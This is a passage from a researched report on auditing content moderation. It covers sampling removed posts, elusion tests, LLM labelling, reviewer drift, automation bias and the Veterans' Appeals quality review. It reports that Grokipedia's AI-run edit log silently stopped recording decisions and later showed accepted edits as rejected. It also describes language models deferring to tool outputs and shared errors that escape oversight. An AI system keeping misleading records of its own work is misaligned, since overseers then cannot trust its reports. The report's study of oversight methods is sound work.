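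Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, could study which pages Grokipedia left out because nearly all of its early articles had the same titles as Wikipedia pages. Shortly after launch, Grokipedia had just under 900,000 articles, compared with about six million in the English Wikipedia. Other things being equal, a Wikipedia page with few readers had an estimated 0.5% chance of inclusion, while one with very many had an 83% chance. Pages with more editorial conflict were also more likely to be included. Wikipedia provided a record of what could have been included, as the raw crawl does for a training set. Grokipedia has since grown to more than six million articles.

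The choice of sources is harder to audit, because nobody outside the company has a list of what Grok could have cited. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, classified almost 600,000 citations in 1,000 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia relied proportionally less on academic and journalistic sources than Wikipedia did, and more on user-generated content, advocacy groups and think tanks. The sample was drawn from heavily revised Wikipedia pages, so it represents neither encyclopedia as a whole. The citations also don't show which available sources Grok left out, whereas a source that Wikipedia editors added and later removed can still be found in the page history.

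Grokipedia publishes a log of suggested changes to each article. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) used it to show that more than three-quarters of the suggestions came from Grok. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. The log also included rejected suggestions and the reasons for rejecting them. Grok once proposed adding a dispute between a politician and a television host, then rejected the idea as too minor. At that point, outsiders could examine Grokipedia's rejected edits much as they could examine Wikipedia's.

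The log later became misleading. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages and found no decision dated after 24 April. They also compared the current log with an earlier archive from Columbia's Tow Center. Many suggestions marked as accepted in the archive were now marked as rejected, apparently because a mass rewrite in March had changed the passages they referred to.

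For the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, the archive showed ten approved edits from the launch week. The current log listed nine of them as rejected, although their content seemed to be in the article. The approval rate for those ten edits, calculated from the current log, would be 10% instead of 100%. DiResta and Robertson discovered the problem only because someone outside the company had kept a copy.

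Grok began checking articles and deciding on suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* adds that neither the company nor Musk had made a new statement about it.

### How far the cases reach

These cases show that totals and logs can hide faults that become fairly obvious once someone sees the material, but not how often this happens. A leaked list may attract little attention unless it contains a surprise, such as a dentist. Most leakers probably also have a grievance, although the German hacker claims to have acted out of technical curiosity rather than suspicion.

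The studies of training data have a different bias. Researchers can rebuild a filter only if its developer has described it well enough, and developers who do so may be more careful than others. These filters also work on public web pages, so they don't involve private messages, and removing a page from the training data does not silence its author. The 42% removal rate for one dialect in C4 is a good reason to check social media filters for the same fault, but it can't be used to estimate how those filters perform.

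Organisations that invite inspectors are not typical. NCMEC opened its list to Concentrix and received a favourable result, but an organisation that expected an embarrassing one would have been less likely to invite inspection. To estimate fairly how often inspection changes the verdict, auditors would need access to filters chosen for reasons unrelated to what those filters had removed.

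## Whether a protected sample can replace full access

A protected sample is a random part of the removed posts that the platform keeps for an outside auditor to examine in a secure setting, while deleting the rest on its normal schedule. The auditor reads a few thousand strangers' posts instead of hundreds of millions, and nobody has to maintain a long-term archive.

### How many removals to check

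Suppose the auditor draws 300 removed posts at random and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all removals were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of wrongful removals is below about 1%.

She needs more posts to measure the share than to put a limit on it. The usual formula for a 95% range is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²,

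where *p* is the share she expects and *m* is the margin of error she will accept. For a share of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is about 3,000.

The number of removed posts hardly affects how large a sample the auditor needs. A sample of 3,000 is about as informative for the 790 million items that Facebook removed in early 2025 as for one million. But it gives only an overall figure, and the auditor needs another 3,000 posts for every combination of language and policy area she wants to measure this well. With 24 languages and ten policy areas, that is 720,000 posts. Reading each post once, at a minute per post, would take 12,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people, which the largest platforms could afford.

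Auditors now use much smaller samples. EU rules require them to justify their sample size and method, but Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) found in *Doing Audits Right?* that the first audit reports varied widely in how much they explained. The accounting firm EY typically tested 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from, and at least 40 if it found exceptions. Such samples can show whether a procedure usually works, but they reveal little about precision. If 10% of removals were wrong, a random sample of 25 removals would contain no mistakes about 7% of the time.

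Even a large sample will rarely catch an isolated fault. If one bad entry on a hash list had caused 1,000 of Facebook's 790 million removals, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.4% chance of including at least one of them. The full 720,000 would include about one on average, and a single mistaken removal would not lead anyone to the faulty entry. Appeals are a better way to find such faults, as they were in the case of the Colombian police cartoon.

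### Why misses cost more

To estimate misses, the auditor samples the posts that stayed up. On the example platform, 0.39% of these break the rules, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 39 misses. Chance could easily make that 27 or 51, a margin of about 30% either way. Even if she knew the filter had correctly removed exactly 16,200 posts, she could only place its recall between about 76% and 86%.

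Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen posts people would have to label to estimate violations of different frequency with 95% confidence:

| Share of posts that break the rules | To within a fifth of the true share | To within a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many posts. On the example platform, estimating the misses to within a fifth would take about 25,000 posts.

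### Strata and weights

A random sample also contains few examples of anything uncommon. For instance, a random sample of 3,000 documents that the C4 word list removed would include fewer than 20 in African American English. To learn how the list treats that dialect, an auditor can sort the documents into groups, called strata, and sample the small ones more heavily. She must then weight each group by its real size.

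Suppose she sorts the 18,000 removals in the running example by how confident the filter was and checks 400 from each group:

| Filter's confidence | Removals | Checked | Found wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 12,000 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Medium | 4,500 | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Low | 1,500 | 400 | 160 | 40% |

She has found 250 mistakes in 1,200 posts, or 21%, but that figure gives far too much weight to the doubtful cases. Multiplying each group's share of mistakes by its real size gives 300 + 900 + 600 = 1,800 wrongful removals, or 10%.

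Stratifying can also reduce the work of finding misses. Wei and colleagues tried it on personal attacks in six Reddit forums. A classifier sorted the visible comments into eight groups by how likely each comment was to contain an attack, and people labelled 50 from each group. Those labels showed which groups were most mixed and so needed more labelling. Wei and colleagues calculated that this would reach a given margin of error with 15% to 42% fewer labels than simple random sampling. A poor classifier reduces the saving but does not bias the result, because people still make the final judgement.

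The researchers had incomplete records of the comments that moderators had removed, so they assumed that every removal was correct. Their recall figures, from 10% on the politics forum to 84% on the legal advice forum, are therefore upper limits. With a protected sample of the removed comments, they could have measured how often removals were correct.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that favours posts with many views and a high risk score, then corrects for this by giving less weight to posts that were more likely to be selected. Using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. But in a simulation that favoured risky posts much more strongly, the margin of error nearly tripled because a few unlikely selections with very large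 weights dominated the estimate.

### The discard pile in litigation

American courts already use random samples to check material that one side cannot see. In a civil lawsuit, each side must give the other the relevant documents it holds. A large company may have millions of documents, so it uses software to discard those that are probably irrelevant. The opponent never sees the discarded documents, and the company may benefit if any of them are damaging. An elusion test checks a random sample of these documents for relevant ones that the software missed. A missed document is like a harmless post in the removed set, since software has wrongly hidden both.

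One detailed protocol comes from a lawsuit over chicken. The plaintiffs alleged that producers had colluded to limit the supply, and the court appointed Maura Grossman, an expert on document review software, to help settle disputes over the search, according to eDiscovery Daily Blog. Gilbert (2018), the magistrate judge, set out the protocol in his *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*:

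1. The party producing the documents draws 500 at random from those its review found relevant, 500 from those a person rejected, and 2,000 from those the software discarded unread.
2. It mixes all 3,000 together and removes any sign of where each came from.
3. A lawyer who knows the case judges every document without seeing the earlier decision.
4. The opponent and Grossman receive a table of the results, an estimate of recall, and a copy of every relevant document that the review had missed, unless it is legally privileged.
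5. If the missed documents are numerous and important, the search continues and the party may have to repeat the test. Grossman decides if the two sides cannot agree, and either can ask the court to review her decision.

When people do the whole review without such software, the protocol replaces the 500 human rejections and 2,000 software discards with 2,500 human rejections.

Suppose a company's reviewers accept 60,000 documents and reject 40,000, while its software discards 900,000. The lawyer samples each group and finds that 450 of 500 accepted documents are relevant, as are 25 of 500 that reviewers rejected and 20 of 2,000 that the software discarded. Scaled up, the company found 54,000 relevant documents, its reviewers wrongly rejected 2,000, and its software wrongly discarded 9,000. Recall is 54,000 ÷ 65,000, or 83%.

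Only 1% of the sampled discards were relevant, but each of those documents represents 450 in the full pile. Chance variation in that part of the sample alone leaves recall between about 78% and 88%. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as decisive. The importance of the missed documents also matters, since one email fixing the price of chicken matters more than nine thousand duplicates of a lunch invitation.

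The protocol has two weaknesses that a moderation audit should avoid. The lawyer who judges the sample works for the party under scrutiny, and the opponent does not receive the documents she judges irrelevant. The test also depends on a complete original collection, because it cannot find documents that an earlier keyword search excluded. Similarly, a sample of removed posts would miss those blocked at upload if the platform left them out of the removed set.

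### Logging a decision without applying it

A platform could let a random few posts stay online instead of keeping removed posts in a secure room. The filter would still log its decision on each one, but the platform would not carry it out. The auditor could then see each post in its original conversation, with the replies and any user reports. This also solves the problem of the fixed threshold described earlier, because some posts above it would stay online for comparison.

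Leaving these posts online is dangerous because most of them break the rules. On the example platform, a sample of 3,000 such posts would leave about 2,700 violations online, some of them perhaps threats or fraud. The platform could always remove posts in the most serious categories, but then the auditor would learn nothing about how well the filter handles those categories.

A safer version is to copy a random share of uploads before the filter runs, then let the filter remove what it normally would. Sekwenz and colleagues distinguish such samples from those taken after moderation, which leave out whatever the filter has already removed. A random 10,000 uploads to the example platform would include about 180 removals and 38 misses, so the auditor could estimate precision and recall from the same sample. The sample would also include posts blocked at upload. But 180 removals are too few for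 a precise estimate, and the platform would have to share thousands of harmless posts with an outsider.

### Labelling with a language model

Language models can make large samples much cheaper to label. At Pinterest, a model labels the sample each day against a written policy, and human reviewers check a random subset. Dobi and colleagues say this is about 15 times faster than using only human reviewers and costs less than a tenth as much. The system measures how often users see violations that are still online, rather than the quality of removals.

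As with fingerprint matching, even a low false-alarm rate distorts the result when violations are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break a rule. If the model finds 900 of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless posts, it adds 999 false violations. The measured total is 1,899, nearly twice the true number. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error around this estimate but would not correct it.

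If people have measured the model's own error rates, the auditor can correct for them:

true share = (measured share − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the share of violations the model finds and *f* is the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags. In the example, (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001) gives back the true share, 0.1%. But if the human check had put *f* at 0.05%, the corrected share would still be more than 50% too high. To measure such a small *f*, people have to check a great many harmless posts. Pinterest normally uses the uncorrected figure and applies the formula only when false flags become a noticeable part of the total, roughly a tenth.

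The main danger in the removed set is that the model makes the same mistakes as the filter. Suppose 90% of removals are correct and the model recognises 95% of those as violations. If it also labels 80% of the wrongful removals as violations, the filter's measured precision is 0.95 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 93.5%, above the true 90%. Testing the model on ordinary harmless posts would not reveal the problem, because the wrongful removals are posts the filter has already misclassified. People therefore have to check a random sample of the removed set. Dobi and colleagues likewise select posts for human checking the same way they select the main sample, because error rates can vary with how risky or popular a post is.

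### Counting errors from the overlap of two checks

If two checks have each found some wrongful removals, an auditor might estimate the total from how many they both found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark a catch, release it and see what share of a second catch is marked. If the first catch is 480 fish, the second is 360 and 96 fish appear in both, the lake holds about 480 × 360 ÷ 96 = 1,800 fish.

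The method assumes that all the fish are about equally easy to catch, and that being caught once does not change a fish's chance of being caught again. Agarwal and colleagues point out that these assumptions do not hold for moderation errors. An obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an internal review and to provoke an appeal.

Suppose the example platform's 1,800 wrongful removals include 600 obvious ones and 1,200 subtle ones. An internal review of every removal catches 60% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, or 480 in all. Appeals catch 50% and 5%, or 360. The expected overlap is 180 obvious mistakes and 6 subtle ones, so the formula gives 480 × 360 ÷ 186, or about 930. This is only about half the true number, because the large overlap among the obvious mistakes makes it look as though few remain uncaught.

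The auditor can still use the two lists to set a minimum. Together they contain 654 different wrongful removals, so there were at least that many if both checks judged correctly. In practice, the overlap is often too small to estimate the total. If 1% of a million removals are wrong and an audit checks 2,000 of the removals, it will find about 20 mistakes. If users have successfully appealed a tenth of all mistakes, about two of those 20 will appear on both lists, and one more or fewer would change the estimate drastically.

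### When reviewers disagree

All these calculations depend on someone deciding whether each removal was right. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, show how auditors can measure disagreement between reviewers using Fleiss' kappa, a score that is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In their demonstration, three reviewers answered a set of questions about 1,528 products. Overall kappa was 0.48, but it ranged from 0.09 to 0.65 on the four questions they report. The data are synthetic, so these figures do not show how often real moderators disagree, but they illustrate how a tolerable overall score can mask very low agreement on one badly worded question.

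Reviewer error can easily exceed sampling error. If 60 of 3,000 sampled removals are wrong, a reviewer who catches all 60 but also marks 1% of the correct removals as wrong will report about 89 mistakes. The measured share is then 3% instead of 2%, and that one-point error is twice the half-point margin the sample was meant to provide.

Several independent reviewers are better than one. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three reviewers found about three percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and wrongly flagged fewer harmless posts, as measured against expert decisions in two policy areas. The reviewers should not see one another's answers or the filter's decision, because either could sway them. Sekwenz and colleagues recommend that at least two people judge each item and that a team of specialists settle disagreements.

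A final ruling doesn't always show how difficult a case was, so the auditor should also publish how the reviewers split. She might report that 2% of removals were judged wrong by every reviewer and 5% by at least one. If the gap is large, the platform should probably rewrite the rule first.

### Who draws the sample

As Agarwal and colleagues argue, someone other than the platform should set the sample size and define the group the sample is drawn from. In the chicken case, the court set the sample sizes in advance, and a party that found them too burdensome could take the dispute to Grossman. A regulator could do the same for platforms by setting the sample size, the group of removals and the margin of error before anyone sees the results.

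The auditor should draw the random sample herself, and only after the platform can no longer change the list of removed posts. If the platform knew earlier which posts she would choose, it could review those more carefully and restore any removed by mistake. The platform could keep every removed post for 60 days, well within the six-month appeal period, and send her a numbered list containing only a fingerprint of each file. She would check that the length of the list matched the published total, draw her numbers and ask for those files. The fingerprints would reveal any substitution. People who had submitted test posts could also check that their own removals were on the list.

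Some files will probably still be missing when the auditor asks for them. If she leaves them out of the calculation, the platform can lower its measured error rate by failing to produce files that show wrongful removals. She should instead report the worst-case bounds described earlier. If 60 of the 3,000 sampled removals were wrong and another 30 files are missing, the share of wrongful removals in the sample is between 2% and 3%, and the platform can narrow that range only by producing the files.

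## Whether human overseers keep to the task they were given

Mandate drift occurs when overseers gradually depart from the task and standard they started with. The overseers can be reviewers who check a filter's decisions, staff who maintain a hash list, or the auditors themselves. Even if an auditor draws a sample well, people have to judge it, and the result means little if they are stricter in December than they were in January.

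In drift, the written rule stays the same, but the people applying it come to read it differently and may not notice. By contrast, when Meta announced in January 2025 that its filters would need more confidence before removing a post, outsiders knew when to expect a difference and could debate the change. An auditor could check for drift by having someone judge old cases again, but a platform that has deleted its removed posts cannot supply them.

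Psychologists have reproduced some causes of drift in the laboratory. For others, the evidence consists of case histories or is mostly theoretical.

### When clear violations become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, half of the dots always came from the blue end of the range, but for the others that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. The second group started to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers hardly changed.

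The same shift occurred in a second study, even though the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become less common. In a third study, with 91 students, they asked some to answer consistently and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. Both groups still shifted. Pay may have helped a little, since in the paper's statistical model, students offered the bonus differed less from the stable group than uninstructed students did, while those given only the instruction differed more. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the shift went the other way.

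The last study is the closest to moderation. Participants played members of an ethics committee and decided whether researchers could carry out each of 240 proposed experiments. When unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Similarly, if reviewers see fewer threats because a filter improves or abuse declines, they might start to treat ordinary rudeness as harassment.

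But people can also make the opposite mistake. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. They missed considerably more weapons when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did.

To find out why the results differed, Lyu and colleagues repeated the dot task online and analysed the answers of 51 people. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. After 200 dots, the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10%. People then called more of the doubtful dots blue when they had no feedback, and fewer when they did. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, so only their cut-off had moved. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they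 rarely answer "blue" any more and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about calling a dot blue.

Platform reviewers probably learn about some of their mistakes from appeals and user reports, but late and incompletely. The experiments therefore don't predict which way a moderation team's standard will move. The participants were also students and online volunteers making quick judgements, and professional reviewers with a detailed rulebook may be steadier.

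An auditor checking removed posts for wrongful removals may start counting borderline cases when clear mistakes become rare. Suppose a platform improves its filter and the share of removals that are wrongful falls from 10% to 2%. If the auditor then also counts borderline cases, which make up another 3% of the sample, she will report 5%. The audit will show the error rate halving when it has fallen by four-fifths.

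### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors, which are following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag. The first could lead a moderator to confirm a wrongful removal, and the second to leave up a threat.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. The design of the review screen could therefore affect a platform's measured precision. A reviewer who can confirm a removal with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it will probably reverse fewer removals.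 The report adds that the strength of this bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

*Power Echoes* (2026), a study of moderation in disputes between unequal parties, cites earlier research in which human moderators relied too much on an algorithm's suggestions, and their judgements came to match its output closely. It also notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement.

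In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He told the *Financial Times*, as quoted in Hindi (2025), that overseers often have many cases and little time. He added that many of the decisions he has studied rest on statistical predictions, which people are not good at making, so he sees no reason to expect them to be good at evaluating them. The point about time applies directly to content moderation, but the one about prediction applies less well because a moderator usually judges a post she can read, while a bail officer has to predict what someone will do.

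Reviewers also overrule software on a large scale. YouTube reports in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software had flagged. They clearly do not always defer to the software, but the figure does not show how many wrong flags they uphold.

An audit will overstate a filter's precision if reviewers defer to the filter even some of the time. On the example platform, where 10% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 3,000 removals would contain about 300 mistakes. If reviewers can see the filter's decisions and go along with a third of those mistakes, they will find about 200 and report a precision of 93% instead of 90%. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this bias.

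### When the measure becomes the task

Managers can rarely tell whether a decision was right, so they track something easier to count, such as successful appeals or cases closed per day. This gives overseers a reason to improve the count. As described earlier, a platform can reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that a fall in misses confirmed after user reports is not in itself an improvement.

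Such measures can also get worse when nothing is wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and confirms 40,000 misses, so the ratio of misses to removals is 4%. It then moves its spam filter into a separate system, which takes 400,000 removals out of the count but almost none of the misses. The ratio rises to 6.7%, and anything above about 5.3% would indicate a recall below 95%. A manager who sees only the ratio might press reviewers to confirm fewer reports.

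The best evidence on this problem comes from the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose random quality review had no appreciable effect. The Board hears appeals from veterans who were denied benefits, mostly disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can go to a federal court, which may send the case back. In 1998 the Board started a programme in which full-time attorneys checked a random share of its judges' draft opinions for legal errors. When they found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it.

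The attorneys checked drafts chosen at random, so any later difference between checked and unchecked cases should be due to the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues made this comparison in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using records of nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Veterans appealed, and the court sent cases back, about as often whether or not an attorney had checked the draft.

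The Board also used the attorneys' findings to calculate an accuracy rate, which it reported to Congress and the public as between 91% and 95%. According to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from Stanford's SIEPR, the Board counted errors extremely deferentially. When a veteran appealed an opinion that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court still sent it back almost three-quarters of the time. Veterans and their lawyers choose which cases to appeal, so this figure can't be applied to all the opinions the attorneys passed. The random comparison avoids this problem.

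An accuracy rate of 91% to 95% meant that the attorneys objected to only 5% to 9% of the drafts they read, so more than nine in ten checked opinions would have gone out unchanged even if every judge had followed their advice. Finding more errors would have allowed the attorneys to correct more opinions but would also have lowered the published rate. Ho and colleagues conclude that the review's two goals, a good accuracy figure and fewer mistakes, conflicted.

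SIEPR quotes Ho as saying that, over time, the Board came to use the review to create an appearance of effectiveness, which fits the definition of drift. David Ames, who had run the review and later helped study it, said it produced "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, the companion article by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme mainly to placate Congress and other outside overseers.

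The Board's attorneys were also under pressure to close more cases. In 2017, around 100 of them told congressional committees that a higher production quota, bad management and inadequate training had kept them from making accurate decisions. The Board later raised its output from about 50,000 cases a year to 85,000 and still reported 94% accuracy.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims had sent back about 80% of the Board of Veterans' Appeals decisions appealed to it over three years. The Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy rate and had lost some of the data, so GAO could not verify the rate for two of the four years it examined.

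Two decades earlier, GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) found that the Board was understating its accuracy. Such a finding could encourage an agency to count errors more leniently, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

The Board has since introduced a "compliance rate", the share of judges who say they have corrected or will correct the errors pointed out to them, and reports that this rate is high. The rate could be useful, but it measures what judges say rather than whether their final opinions are right.

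### Lists and rules with a second job

A list can also be used for a purpose its makers never intended. C4, for example, was filtered with a list of rude words meant for search suggestions. Removing too many words from search suggestions does little harm, but nobody seems to have reconsidered the list before using it to choose what a language model would learn from.

Levari and colleagues note that project managers call this kind of expansion "scope creep" and military commanders call it "mission creep". It can happen without anyone's judgement changing, so an audit that compares reviewers' decisions with the list will not detect it. An auditor would have to ask what the list was for. The evidence here consists of individual cases, including the terrorism database described earlier, whose managers announced each expansion. These cases can't show how often lists spread to new uses without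 an announcement.

### Errors that everyone shares

YouTube says that human review both trains its software and checks it. This is efficient, but the filter can learn a mistake from the human decisions, and the check can then miss it.

Suppose 600 of the example platform's 1,800 wrongful removals come from one misunderstanding. The filter, the reviewers and the appeals staff all treat a slur as hateful even when members of the group it targets use it among themselves. Reviewers who catch the other 1,200 mistakes will estimate precision at 93%. The 600 authors will also lose their appeals, so the number of reversals won't reveal the problem either. If the platform trains its next filter on these decisions, the new filter will probably make the same mistake. An auditor who understands the slang can't check the decisions once the posts are gone.

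Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are keeping to their task. If they all misunderstand it in the same way, they will agree, and the quality report will look excellent. Disagreement at least shows that somebody should look again. *Venire* (2024), a study of volunteer moderators, cites findings that members of the same team disagree at modest but concerning rates.

A platform can create a similar problem by using the same test posts too often. If its engineers adjust the filter until it does well on a known audit set, it may still perform badly on new posts. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reviewers from different backgrounds, deliberately difficult test cases and regular replacement of the test set, but they expect these only to reduce the problem.

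In theory, this is the most worrying cause of drift, but it is also the least well measured. Agarwal and colleagues present no data on how common it is. Later reviewers sometimes correct an earlier error, as they did in the 210 successful appeals over the Colombian police cartoon. To measure shared errors, a platform would have to ask people who know the language and community, but did not learn the rules from its trainers, to review a random sample of its removals.

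### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In the spring of 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to send many reviewers home. The company considered limiting enforcement to what the remaining staff could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos online. It chose to let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some would break no rules. The table compares the last quarter before this change took full effect with the first quarter after. The counts of appeals and reinstatements come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, and the figure of 11.4 million removals comes from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

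| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About half as many | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | About 0.7% | 1.4% |

Users appealed roughly 3% of removals in both quarters, but twice as many of the appeals succeeded in the second. This strongly suggests that the filter was making more mistakes, as YouTube had said it would. The company accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, where removals more than tripled.

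The figures do not isolate the value of human review, because YouTube changed several things at once. It removed a wider range of videos, put extra resources into appeals and stopped issuing strikes for most videos removed without human review. Uploaders who received no strike had less reason to appeal. If YouTube was right to reinstate those videos, the 1.4% is a minimum for the share of wrongful removals. The true share could have been much higher, because about 97% of the removals were not appealed.

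This was an announced policy change rather than drift, and outsiders could interpret the numbers because they knew when and why the policy had changed. Without the announcement, they might have taken the extra removals for a wave of abuse. In notes dated June 2020, Google also says it had changed its total for appeals to count only those against video removals and had corrected the reinstatement figures for late 2019. Anyone who compared an old copy of the report with a new one without reading these notes could have mistaken the correction for a change in moderation.

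### Language models as overseers

YouTube's reviewers were absent because of an emergency, but platforms are now reducing human review deliberately. Meta is moving to AI-first enforcement in stages, as described earlier, and Pinterest already uses a language model to label its daily samples. Agarwal and colleagues write that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the software decides them.

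Some kinds of drift should not affect language models. They don't get tired, and if a platform gives an unchanged model the same instructions and submits each post separately, its decision on one post cannot depend on how many threats it processed that morning. But replacing the model with a newer version can change the standard applied to millions of posts overnight, even if the written policy stays the same.

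A model may also defer to other software. *Trusting the Tool* gives language models the results of an automated analysis tool while they look for security flaws in code. It tests whether the models rely too much on the tool's assurances and tries remedies that researchers developed for people. Platforms that give an AI reviewer the filter's score along with the post should run a similar test.

Shared errors are a bigger concern. If a company trains both the filter and the AI reviewer on its past decisions, both may learn the same misunderstanding. Meta requires a new system to outperform the old one in Meta's own tests, but this doesn't rule out a shared error, because the tests depend on somebody's judgement of which answers are correct. To rule it out, people from outside the company would have to supply at least some of those answers.

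### Safeguards for overseers

Blind second review has the best experimental support. The second reviewer sees the post and the rule but not the filter's verdict or a colleague's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports experiments in which people relied less on an AI recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. Explaining the recommendation can make people rely on it more, unless they can check it easily. The Board of Veterans' Appeals did not use blind review, because its attorneys read the judge's draft before deciding whether to object. Blind review does not help if both reviewers misunderstand the rule in the same way.

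It also takes more staff time, so platforms may want to reserve it for a random sample and for doubtful cases. *Venire* describes software that learns from a forum's records to predict which cases moderators would disagree about and sends those to a panel. In a trial, moderators used it to settle difficult cases with more confidence. But confident moderators can still be wrong, and the software would not send a case to a panel if it predicted that the whole team would make the same error.

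An auditor can also hide known test cases among the posts that reviewers judge, much as airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into real X-ray scans. If 50 reviewers each see four hidden cases a day among 400 ordinary posts, the team judges 200 test cases a day. If the team gets 90% right in January and 80% in June, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A single reviewer would need 50 working days to judge that many cases. Concentrix reported no such tests in its review of NCMEC's list.

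Test cases are useful for detecting drift, but it is less certain that they correct it. Telling reviewers their results gives them feedback, and in the dot experiment feedback made people miss more of the rare targets. A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues, with rounded and bumpy shapes, suggests that this effect can last. People who first did the task with feedback kept their overly cautious standard when they later worked without it, instead of widening it. The hidden test cases should therefore include both harmless posts and violations, and reviewers should learn about both kinds of mistake. An outside panel should settle the correct answers, because otherwise reviewers will score well by sharing the platform's errors. The platform would also have to keep some removed posts to use as test cases.

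A written mandate with dated versions makes drift easier to detect, because an auditor can look up which rule applied on the day of a decision. Agarwal and colleagues want every audit to record the policy and software versions used in both the original decision and the second review. Without written procedures, the Board of Veterans' Appeals took until December 2024 to adopt a standard method for calculating its accuracy rate, more than 20 years after the quality review began. But writing the standard down will probably not keep people to it. The students who were explicitly told to be consistent shifted anyway, and Reuell, in *The Problem with Solving Problems*, quotes a comment on that study that being aware of the problem is not enough to prevent it.

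There is little evidence for or against rotation, the regular replacement of reviewers or auditors. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), which draws on interviews with officials at many US agencies, says every programme must decide who should review decisions and for how long, but no single approach suits them all. Newcomers may notice habits that the old team takes for granted. However, standards in the dot experiments shifted within a few hundred judgements, so replacing people once a year would be too slow to prevent that. Rotation also loses experience, and newcomers trained by the old team may inherit its mistakes.

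The main argument for having an outside body fix the settings of an audit is that the organization being audited otherwise chooses them itself. Platforms now control the sample size and the definition of the group, as discussed earlier, and also the confidence level and the standard for granting appeals, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. The Board of Veterans' Appeals likewise chose how to count its own errors. Nobody has tested whether outside control would have made the Board's review effective, but it would at least have kept the people who benefited from a low count from defining what an error was.

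An outside body also needs enough power to enforce its recommendations. The Board has carried out two of the four recommendations GAO made in 2023 and part of a third. It rejected the fourth, a study of whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, because it said judges must be independent and cases differ. GAO still recommends the study but cannot require it. A regulator that sets the terms of a platform audit should be able to require such a study.

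Expiry dates would make an entry on a list lapse unless someone approved it again. There seem to be no trials of this, but it would have addressed known faults. For instance, someone would eventually have rechecked the Australian dentist's repaired website. Expiry dates for word lists, web addresses and political images would take little effort and are probably worth having. Each list should also state its purpose, so that a reviewer can question new uses as well as old entries.

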